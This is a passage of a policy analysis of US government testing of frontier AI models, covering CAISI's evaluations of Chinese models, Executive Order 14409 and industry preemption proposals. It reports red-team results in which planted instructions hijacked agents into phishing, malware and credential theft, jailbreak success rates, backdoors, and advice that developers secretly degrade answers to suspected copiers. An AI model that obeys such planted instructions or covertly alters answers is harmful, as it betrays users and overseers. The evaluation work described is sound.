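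However, such laws usually operate after the harm has occurred. A rejected applicant may never learn that a model was involved, and each employer sees only its own decisions. If thousands of employers use the same model, one test before release could find a fault that would otherwise take many separate complaints to establish.

The government relies on prosecution to deal with fraud. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritize cases under the identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud laws. But the instruction covers only people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or to commit other crimes during a break-in. A criminal who clones a woman's voice and calls her parents to ask for money may not have broken into anything. The wire fraud law still applies to that call, but the order does not make the case a priority.

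Prosecutors can't measure how readily a new model helps with a scam, or whether the developer's safeguards would stop it. The British government considers this a job for its testing institute, whose security remit also includes child sexual abuse. A security institute can therefore test for both risks without returning to bias or speech, so the American decision to leave out scams and child sexual abuse was a choice about priorities.

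The companies agree that child safety needs rules but disagree about who should write them. OpenAI would leave "youth protection" to the states. Google wants a federal law that would require chatbots to filter sexual and romantic content for children, remind them that they are not talking to a person, and avoid features that encourage emotional dependence or compulsive use. Google did not propose that a government body test models against these requirements before release.

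In the meantime, developers test their own models. One developer, evidently Google, reports in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that it evaluates its models for "child safety harms" and persuasion as well as offensive cybersecurity. This somewhat weakens Google's argument that the problems of chatbots are "distinct" from those of frontier models. The legal remedies may well differ, but a developer can evaluate the same model for both kinds of problem. Self-testing is better than nothing, but developers considered it inadequate for weapons risks and asked the government to check their work.

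The technical case for leaving a risk out of government tests is strongest for mental health, although the potential harm to people also makes this exclusion the hardest to accept. Google proposed that a chatbot should pause when a user raises suicide or self-harm and direct the person to crisis services. A state official, a university or a journalist can check this on the public product without secret knowledge, early access or a version with reduced safeguards, so a government institute's advantages matter little.

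A rule of that kind covers only explicit requests for help. It would be much harder to find out whether months of conversation make a lonely person more dependent or distressed. Researchers would need long studies and probably the companies' usage records, which outsiders cannot get by buying a subscription. They would also want the results before millions of people had used the product, because a death by suicide is as irreversible as any harm on the security list.

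Critics also object that the federal government declines to test for these harms while telling states not to regulate them. This objection only partly fits the companies' positions. OpenAI's blueprint would preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" and leave other subjects to the states. Anthropic wanted any preemption to be narrower still. Google's 2025 request was less clear, because it covered state laws "that affect frontier AI models", and a law on children's chatbots affects the model that runs them. The objection is stronger against Trump's order on state AI laws and the House draft that would preempt them for three years.

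States may lack the means to use the authority they keep. Lehane, who had frontier safety in mind, warned against "mission creep" and argued that states should not conduct "highly technical reviews", which he thought federal experts could do better. But OpenAI would leave the protection of young people to the states, and finding out how a model behaves over months of conversation with a distressed teenager also requires a highly technical review.

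## Requests that the institute test Chinese models

CAISI's 2025 remit also covers models from developers that have no signed agreement with the US government. Since September 2025 it has published evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). OpenAI and Anthropic compete with all three, and both had asked the government to test foreign models. OpenAI separately proposed limits on the use of Chinese models, which some press accounts treated as its main request.

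### Testing without the developer's consent

The Chinese models in these evaluations are open-weight, so CAISI can download them. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff copied the weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. Z.ai could not limit the length of the test, supply a faulty version or ask the institute to keep the results private.

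The tests usually come too late to change the model. When testers find a flaw in an American developer's filters, the developer can fix it before launch or soon after. Z.ai can improve its next model but can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. The results are therefore useful mainly to businesses deciding whether to adopt a model and to people who must defend against its misuse. The tests can still fill a gap, because the voluntary federal review under Executive Order 14409 excludes open-weight models.

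Kimi K3 was a partial exception. Moonshot launched it on July 16, 2026 and planned to release the weights by July 27. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, before the weights were due. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted at the time.

American developers still have a part in these tests, because CAISI compares the Chinese models with theirs. To measure cyber and other abilities for the GLM-5.2 report, it used versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off. The public can't get those versions, so the developers presumably supplied them.

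Chinese developers publish few safety results of their own. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models, and only nine models had one at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately.

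### Requests to test and requests to ban

DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that anyone could download, in January 2025, and both American companies cited it in their March submissions to the White House. Anthropic reported that R1 had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Anthropic did not consider R1 capable enough to threaten national security directly, but thought a later model might be. It therefore wanted the federal testing it proposed to cover models "foreign or domestic".

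Anthropic recommended slowing Chinese developers by tightening export controls on the chips they use. Its testing proposals did not include a ban on Chinese models. It discussed DeepSeek again after a congressional hearing that June, in what appear to be its written answers (U.S. Congress, 2025). It wrote that Chinese models "often lack basic safeguards" and gave this as a reason for the United States to lead in setting international norms.

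OpenAI's request was more openly about competition. Lehane proposed that the government compare American AI with that of "competitors and adversaries" and check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". A back door is a hidden behavior that someone can trigger later. He suggested that the Commerce Department oversee this work, perhaps through a reimagined US AISI. He also called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and warned that building on its models in critical infrastructure was as risky as relying on Huawei, because the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate them.

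OpenAI proposed the ban in a different part of its submission, on export controls. It listed security requirements that "could" protect American technology in the data centers of friendly countries, including a ban on Chinese-made equipment and on Chinese models that "violate user privacy and create security risks".

TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* reported that OpenAI had asked for DeepSeek to be banned from governments, the military and intelligence services. Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's manifesto* (2025) described OpenAI as urging the government to "ban its Chinese competitor". Both went further than OpenAI's passage, which does not name DeepSeek and mentions military and intelligence services only in a proposal to stop data centers from working with those of China and countries aligned with it. But the connection to DeepSeek is clear, because Lehane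 had written a few pages earlier that its users gave up "their privacy and security". OpenAI also did not propose using the government's tests to decide which models to ban.

In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. NIST's list of CAISI's related duties, such as comparing American and "adversary" systems and looking for malign foreign influence, is close to what OpenAI had asked for. The administration added the duty to publish, which neither company had included in its testing proposals.

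### The evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's first evaluation under the plan came out on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Some were public, and others were private benchmarks that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

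The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where NIST put the American lead at more than 20%. In December, CAISI published scores on eight benchmarks for six of the seven models and for Moonshot's new Kimi K2 Thinking. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
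|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 | 83.2 |
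| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 | 84.3 |

DeepSeek was far behind on cyber tasks but had almost caught up on MMLU-Pro. The result also depends on which American model it is compared with. DeepSeek's V3.1 outscored Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on six. The comparison with gpt-oss would have mattered most to a business that wanted to run a model on its own computers, because it could not download GPT-5 or Opus 4.

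NIST said in its announcement that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. Its evidence was that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini.

The security results were much worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested agents, which are models that use tools such as email to carry out tasks, by planting malicious instructions to divert them from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on frontier American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

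CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This is consistent with what Anthropic had reported about R1 in March.

In the political test, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. NIST's announcement gives only ratios for this test and the hijacking test, so a reader can't tell whether "12 times" means 60% against 5% or 6% against 0.5%. Those would be very different risks for a business.

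None of the main findings concerned back doors, the first thing OpenAI had wanted the government to look for. A back door that is activated only by a secret trigger might not show up in ordinary tests.

### Kimi, GLM and the later DeepSeek model

CAISI found in its December report that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The model's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An American company using the model in English would therefore rarely have noticed the censorship.

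CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It combined results from nine benchmarks into a single figure using a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations. The method assigns each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

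CAISI gives each model the ability score that best fits all the results, on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the test, scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

In DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models only two months old. DeepSeek's results differ from CAISI's mostly because they used different tests. V4 Pro was close to the frontier on well-known public benchmarks, scoring 90% on a set of science questions, compared with 96% for GPT-5.5. On a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek could not have trained V4 Pro on the private test, so that result is probably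 the better guide to the model's general ability.

By July the gap with American models was smaller. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable overall as an American model from December and about as good at cyber tasks as one from February. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attack code without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did, but none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it.

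Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In 41 tasks that required exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, K3 never achieved full control, while the best models did so in about 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tests.

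CAISI's latest published assessment of a Chinese model appears to be its September 17 report on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which it called the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. CAISI published this and the two July reports after the reported June order to stop releasing test findings.

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on September 29 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The tests found that the model could build complete exploits on its own, an ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. CAISI's earlier, similar assessment of the model's ability is useful because Anthropic was reporting on a competitor.

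### Copying allegations and new proposals for restrictions

Much of the political pressure in 2026 came from claims that Chinese companies had copied American models through distillation. This means training a model on another model's answers, which gives it some of the other model's ability without the developer paying to develop it. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. The agencies advised American developers to secretly alter their models' answers to users they strongly suspected of it.

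In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. After consulting frontier developers, the committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress came from American models. They recommended finding out where Chinese models are used, penalizing illicit copying and building an American alternative.

CAISI's evaluations don't settle the copying claims because they measure what a model can do, not how it learned to do it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain why K3 was weak at exploits. That is possible, but a model trained without copying could have the same weakness.

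A government could respond to copying with sanctions or lawsuits, without further tests. It could also test Chinese models without banning them. In August, Remler (2026) argued in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that neither a ban nor ignoring the risks would serve American interests.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposed that federal agencies ban from government systems and devices any frontier AI system that has not undergone a "recognized safety evaluation". In sensitive settings, agencies would also stop buying products that rely on unevaluated models. The proposal does not name China and would not restrict private businesses.

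Read literally, OpenAI's request would require a model to be evaluated but would not set a passing score. CAISI has evaluated DeepSeek's R1-0528, which did very badly. But OpenAI also wanted the evaluation to cover a system "as deployed", with its safeguards, so CAISI's tests of downloaded weights would probably not count. An American cloud company that offered a Chinese model with the company's own filters might be able to get that version evaluated.

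The effect would still be unequal. OpenAI and Anthropic already have testing agreements, so they could probably qualify easily. A Chinese developer would need an evaluator recognized by the US government, and Meta, which has no announced agreement with CAISI, might need one too. If CAISI were responsible for recognizing evaluators, its choice of which models to evaluate would help determine which developers could sell to the government.

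### Whether the tests favor American companies

American developers stand to gain from official findings that cheaper rivals are unsafe. The Internet Governance Project accused OpenAI of playing "the geopolitical card" six months before CAISI published anything about DeepSeek. When CAISI's evaluation came out, *The DeepSeek Report* (2025), a blog post by the marketing firm Winsome Marketing, objected that the evaluation's timing and Lutnick's language made it impossible to read as purely technical, but accepted that the findings might still be right.

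The criticism of Lutnick is fair. He said the report proved that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The first claim is hard to reconcile with the near-ties on general knowledge and with CAISI's later reports, which describe a rival only months behind. The hijacking and jailbreak results better support the second claim, but they were about DeepSeek, not foreign AI in general.

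The choice of comparison model favored the Americans on cost in 2025. NIST's headline finding about "comparable U.S. models" was based on one inexpensive model, and NIST did not explain in the announcement why CAISI had picked it. The House committees later found that low cost was one reason American companies were turning to Chinese models, which suggests that many buyers had not reached CAISI's conclusion about cost.

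CAISI was more open about its method in 2026. For V4 Pro, it excluded American models that were clearly weaker or cost clearly more per token (the small unit of text by which developers bill), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It compared the total cost of tasks that both models had solved, since a model with a low price per token may use more tokens. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI's decision to publish these results makes it unlikely that it was trying to protect OpenAI's sales.

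There is less support for the claim that the benchmarks themselves were biased. OpenAI developed two of the benchmarks that CAISI used for V4 Pro, but DeepSeek's model did fairly well on both, scoring 74% on each against 79% and 81% for GPT-5.5. It trailed GPT-5.5 most on tests by CAISI and an independent foundation. CAISI also said that it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had written, without which the scores would have been 5% to 10% lower.

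The safeguard comparisons are more open to challenge because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 directly from its weights but reached the American models through their commercial services, where additional filters can block a request. CAISI acknowledged that testing Z.ai's own service might have given different results, especially on security. The comparison is still relevant to criminal misuse, since a criminal can download the model and even remove the refusals that Z.ai trained into it. But a business that uses a Chinese model through a service with good filters may be safer than the scores imply.

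The political test was one-sided by design. CAISI counted Chinese Communist Party narratives and reported no matching count of American government ones, so a Chinese model was always likely to do worse. The count is a weak basis for ranking models by quality, although the Action Plan had directed CAISI to look for foreign influence and a buyer may reasonably want to know about it. CAISI left political content out of its published reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which makes them more useful for learning what the models can do.

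## Voluntary testing in return for relief from state laws

CAISI can test a Chinese open-weight model without asking its developer, but it needs the consent of any American developer that keeps its model's weights private. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested encouraging developers to consent by exempting companies from certain state laws if they let federal officials examine their models.

OpenAI's submission to the White House puts the proposal first among its five policy areas, under the heading "Preemption: Ensuring the Freedom to Innovate". The proposal mentions the testing institute only as one possible way to carry it out, in the phrase "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". OpenAI was mainly asking for relief from state laws, and it offered testing in return.

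### How the exchange would work

A company would first join a partnership with the federal government. Lehane wrote that officials would work with large developers and start-ups "on a purely voluntary and optional basis".

A company that joined would deal with the government through a single "front door" run by the Commerce Department, which would bring in other agencies. Without it, a developer might have to approach the Energy Department about nuclear questions and the National Security Agency about hacking, because the government's expertise is scattered.

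The government would then examine the company's models, partly through "testing capabilities on the secure premises of federal agencies". The submission doesn't specify when a company would hand over a model, which version the testers would get, or what would happen if the model did badly.

It is more specific about what companies would receive: classified warnings about threats, an easier route to government contracts, strong protection for information they shared, and "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security".

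Preemption normally displaces a state law for everyone. OpenAI wanted it only for "participating companies", so a developer that did not join the federal program would still have had to obey state laws. Strict state laws would therefore have made the program more attractive. Lehane said in an interview that Insurance Journal published that part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff".

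OpenAI complained about more state legislation than the relief would have covered. Its submission objected to 781 AI bills then before state legislatures, but most of them probably had little to do with frontier model security. *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?* (Nguyen, 2025) lists examples that include bills on political deception, fake intimate images and the use of AI by utilities. OpenAI's own example of a law it wanted relief from was California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed more than five months earlier. The company was mostly seeking protection from laws that states might pass later.

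### The part only Congress could grant

OpenAI acknowledged the main legal obstacle in a footnote, writing that preemption of state laws "will require an act of Congress". The administration could set up a point of contact for developers, test models and share intelligence on its own authority, but it could not exempt developers from state laws.

The footnote attracted attention in December 2025, when Trump announced that he would sign an order on state AI laws. National Law Review suggested that OpenAI might already have undermined the order's legal basis. This overstates the footnote's importance, because a company's comment does not bind courts or presidents, and OpenAI was only describing the usual view of who can displace state law. But the footnote shows that OpenAI knew the White House could not provide relief from state laws alone.

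The administration then provided much of what it could. CAISI became industry's main point of contact in June 2025, and by May 2026 it had testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Congress had still not preempted state AI laws by early December 2026, so all five companies had agreed to testing without the exemption. Some may have hoped it would follow, and an exemption might have persuaded them to give testers more time or deeper access. But the agreements make it hard to argue that the government has to offer relief from state laws to get developers to take part at all.

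### The case for keeping tests voluntary

A voluntary institute can be a good idea even if companies get nothing from Congress in return. One argument for it is that companies show more to a partner than to a regulator. A developer that hands over its internal policies and a model without safeguards is giving testers evidence of its own weaknesses. If the testers could fine the company or block a release, its lawyers would probably advise it to provide only what the law required.

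OpenAI and Anthropic were open with testers in 2025, which fits this argument, and a law that secured the same candor would be hard to write. But nobody knows what the same companies would have given a regulator, and voluntary access can fail completely, as it did with Claude 3 and Mythos 5.1. A statute could also set a minimum and leave anything beyond it to cooperation.

Another argument is that the tests are too immature to enforce. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, told the White House in March 2025 that the science of AI safety was "still nascent". It asked for programs that would support "voluntary pre- and post-deployment evaluations by government experts", and for test facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons.

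The joint tests of late 2024, in which unchanged models scored differently from one month to the next, support the forum's caution. If a law had barred the launch of any model that scored above 40% on UK AISI's apprentice-level cyber challenges, the same model could have launched under the first set of results but not the second. Microsoft and NIST evidently considered the existing methods inadequate fourteen months after the forum's letter, when Microsoft announced that it would work with NIST on "more systematic and reproducible approaches" to adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

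This is a strong reason not to let a test score decide whether a company may release a model, but a much weaker reason to let the company decide whether to be tested. Under the second set of rules in the Heron example, Alder has to submit its model but may release it whatever the testers find, so an unreliable score does limited damage. Testers would also improve their methods faster if they saw every important model.

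Rules written now might also become outdated. According to OpenAI's submission, computers once took about 20 years to beat humans at a new benchmark, but by 2025 they took one or two. A benchmark named in a statute could be useless by the time officials began enforcing the law. Google argued in its response that technical standards may work better than "specific terms or thresholds in law or policy", because they keep pace with the technology more easily.

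One such threshold is the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. Some existing rules use 10²⁶ operations as a placeholder definition of a frontier model. Google wrote in June 2026 that such a count is "both over- and under-broad", since it can cover models that pose little danger and miss others that pose more. But Google was willing to start with that number until NIST or a new regulator could replace it with a test of what models can do. Congress could treat a duty to be tested the same way, by enacting the duty and letting an agency revise the details. Agencies can be slow to revise their rules, but they are usually faster than Congress.

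Only the argument about candor directly favors voluntary testing over required testing. The others are mostly about how to write a law and how much should depend on a test score.

### The problem with replacing a law by an optional test

OpenAI's proposal would have given a company relief from state laws for taking part in federal testing, whatever the tests found. Suppose a state required developers to prevent their models from helping attackers damage water treatment plants. Alder joins the federal partnership and submits its model Heron for testing. The testers find that Heron can write the attack code and that its safeguards fail after four hours. Alder may still release Heron on March 1, because the state rule that might have forced it to strengthen the safeguards no longer applies and no federal rule has replaced it.

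Under the exchange, a developer that refused to join would still have had to follow state law, which is a point in OpenAI's favor. But the companies with the most capable models were the most likely to join, because the government most wanted to test those models and their developers had the most to gain from relief. State law would then have applied mainly to companies with less capable models.

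OpenAI also did not define participation, so a company might have qualified for relief by sharing one model a few days before launch. Congress could have set a minimum period of access and required companies to share a version with reduced safeguards. The partnership would then have looked more like a set of legal conditions, and a company that failed to meet them would have lost its exemption.

Dean Ball, who had complained in 2024 about the secrecy of the institute's agreements, told Nguyen that OpenAI's preemption proposal "confuses me a little bit, as someone who's thought about this issue a lot". Nguyen explained that the proposal included no national framework to replace the state laws it would displace. Ball's criticism is more telling because he also wanted to preempt state laws. He later published his own preemption proposal in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, citing Trump's call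 for a federal framework.

OpenAI proposed that the government coordinate technical standards for evaluating frontier models and protecting them against national-security risks, so Nguyen slightly overstated the case when she wrote that any notion of how AI should be governed was "strikingly absent". But OpenAI did not name the standards or propose requiring anyone to follow them.

The trade association TechNet came closer to proposing a replacement for state laws. According to Axios, it asked for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models "until national standards are adopted". But the moratorium would have begun at once, and Congress might never agree on the standards. Companies that benefited from the moratorium would also have had less reason to press Congress to adopt them.

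OpenAI did not respond to Nguyen's request for comment. Lehane had offered a partial defense in his earlier interview, predicting that state requirements would be nowhere near as good as federal ones. He may well be right if the federal system is strong, but the submission had not described such a system. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* was sympathetic to the exchange and warned that the United States could lose its lead over China if state laws were restrictive. That argument supports displacing state laws but does not settle what should replace them.

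OpenAI endorsed required testing in June 2026, which suggests that it no longer thought a purely voluntary arrangement was enough. The objection still came up in debates about other plans. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a commentary on a later federal proposal, argued that the plan would override the most important state laws and replace them with "essentially nothing".

### What Google, Microsoft, xAI and Meta wanted from the institute

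Google also wanted voluntary testing and relief from state laws, but it did not make one a condition of the other. In its March 2025 response, Google asked the administration to support preemption of state laws affecting frontier models. It wanted the Commerce Department and NIST to lead in creating "voluntary technical evaluations for major AI risks". It also wanted them to write security guidelines, research tamper-resistant safeguards, and help a private testing industry grow.

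Google opposed "duplicative pre-deployment testing" as a condition of entering a market, and wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of models. Both passages are about foreign governments, so they are weak evidence that Google would have fought a testing law in the United States. Still, a company that disliked such checkpoints abroad is unlikely to have welcomed them in the United States.

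By June 2026 Google was prepared to accept binding rules from a different kind of body. It proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, which the industry would pay for and a federal agency would supervise. The proposal was modeled partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Independent directors and industry representatives would sit on FARO's board. FARO could pay market salaries, which would help with the hiring problem that CAISI faces.

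Before releasing a substantially new frontier model, a developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework. Outside auditors would review this once a year and send FARO a confidential report. At first they would check only whether the developer had followed its procedures. They might audit the models themselves later, once FARO had adopted technical standards.

Under Google's proposal, the government's own testing would change little. Google wrote that developers should give officials early access to models that advance the state of the art in sensitive security fields, as outlined in Executive Order 14409, under which review is voluntary. Google's section on frontier AI gives NIST a possible role in defining a frontier model but does not mention CAISI. Google plainly did not expect CAISI to become the industry's regulator, though the omission is not a sign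 of hostility, since Google DeepMind had signed an agreement with the institute a month earlier.

Microsoft seems to have asked for little in 2025. Summaries of its response by Axios and by PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI* mention support for NIST and for laws against deepfake fraud, but no request about the institute. In its clearest statement, made with its testing agreements in May 2026, Microsoft wrote that companies need to work with governments when they test for the most serious security and public-safety risks, because bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI have expertise that companies lack.

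Microsoft compared this work to stress-testing a car's airbags, seatbelts and brakes. Carmakers must meet legal safety standards, but Microsoft did not argue for or against a legal duty to test AI models. Its British agreement also covers research on how chatbots deal with people in "sensitive contexts". That subject lies outside CAISI's main remit, so Microsoft was apparently willing to work with a government on more than weapons and hacking.

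xAI has no known position on the institute from 2025. It does not appear to have sent any of the 10,068 responses to the White House's request in NITRD's official collection, *Comments Received in Response to*. It agreed to pre-release testing in May 2026, and Tech Newsday's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share AI models with U.S. government* (2026) reported that officials could examine its models with some safeguards reduced or removed. The agreement does not show whether xAI would have preferred a stronger institute, a weaker one or none.

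Meta's priority was to keep open-weight models free of restrictions. Platformer obtained Meta's 2025 submission and reported in *America crafts an AI action plan* that most of it made the case for such models. PYMNTS reported that Meta had also warned about the cost of differing state rules. Neither outlet reported a request from Meta about the institute. The closest thing to a Meta position is the Frontier Model Forum's request for voluntary evaluations, which Meta supported at least as a member.

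Meta was also the slowest to sign. In June 2026 the New York Times reported that the administration was emailing the company to press it to submit its models for review, according to Reuters. Meta had launched its Muse Spark model in April and was the only major American developer without an agreement. According to Quartz (2026), Meta spokesman Francis Brennan told the newspaper that the company shared the goal of "robust and secure frontier AI" and expected to reach a deal. Meta could legally have refused, but few large companies would want to be alone in refusing a White House request. On August 4 it joined Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at a meeting in Washington to go over the administration's draft rules for voluntary review, according to Fortune (2026).

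## Voluntary federal review in 2026 and the releases it held back

The rules that officials went over with the companies on August 4 came from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. Between those dates, before the rules existed, the government held back both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. It used export-control law against Anthropic but only made a request to OpenAI.

### What the order provides

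Under the order published in the Federal Register, review has two steps. First, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The order gave officials 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of cyber ability and choose the threshold a model must reach to be covered. A developer can ask for a decision while the model is still in development, but it can't determine this itself unless officials share the threshold.

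A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get the model early so they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

Press accounts often describe this as 30 days before public release, which can come much later. Suppose Alder, the company in the earlier example, plans to share its model Heron with a dozen utilities on February 1 and sell it to everyone from March 1. Counting 30 days back from the public launch, the government would get Heron on January 30. Under the order's wording, it could get Heron on January 2. The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so Alder could offer the government only two days.

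Companies could take most comfort from a clause near the end of Section 3, which provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause prevents officials from treating Section 3 as a source of licensing power, but it doesn't limit their powers under other laws, which Section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also gives nobody a right to sue under the order, so a developer whose review dragged on would have no remedy under it.

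The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned clients that the review windows and the list of trusted partners "could harden into de facto compliance expectations", and this happened within the month.

### What companies wanted from the draft

On May 19 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Reflection AI on a planned executive order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but called off the ceremony at the last minute. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

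Two accounts differ on who changed his mind, though both may be true. SiliconANGLE mentions objections from several prominent technology executives. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, points to reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had raised concerns.

The draft order would have asked developers to submit models for review up to 90 days before release. The signed order cut this to 30 days, which was the main change. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product launches, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. A summary by Tech Jack Solutions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for only 14 days. That claim may be unreliable, because the White House has not confirmed it and the summary calls the 90-day review mandatory,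 while EDUCAUSE and Reuters describe the draft as voluntary.

Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the signed order was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on May 22.

The developers bargained over the length of a voluntary review, so they probably expected to take part. A company that meant to ignore the review would have had little reason to care whether it lasted 30 days or 90. Ninety days is also a long time in this market, where Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 84 days.

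Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) that it had spent ten weeks working with the government on the approach behind the order. IAPP reported that White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the result a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry".

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. The two were the same model with different safeguards, as were their successors. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

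The government had seen Fable 5 before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the US government and UK AISI among the testers who spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None found a "universal" jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The Miami Herald reported that a person close to the company said the government had approved the release.

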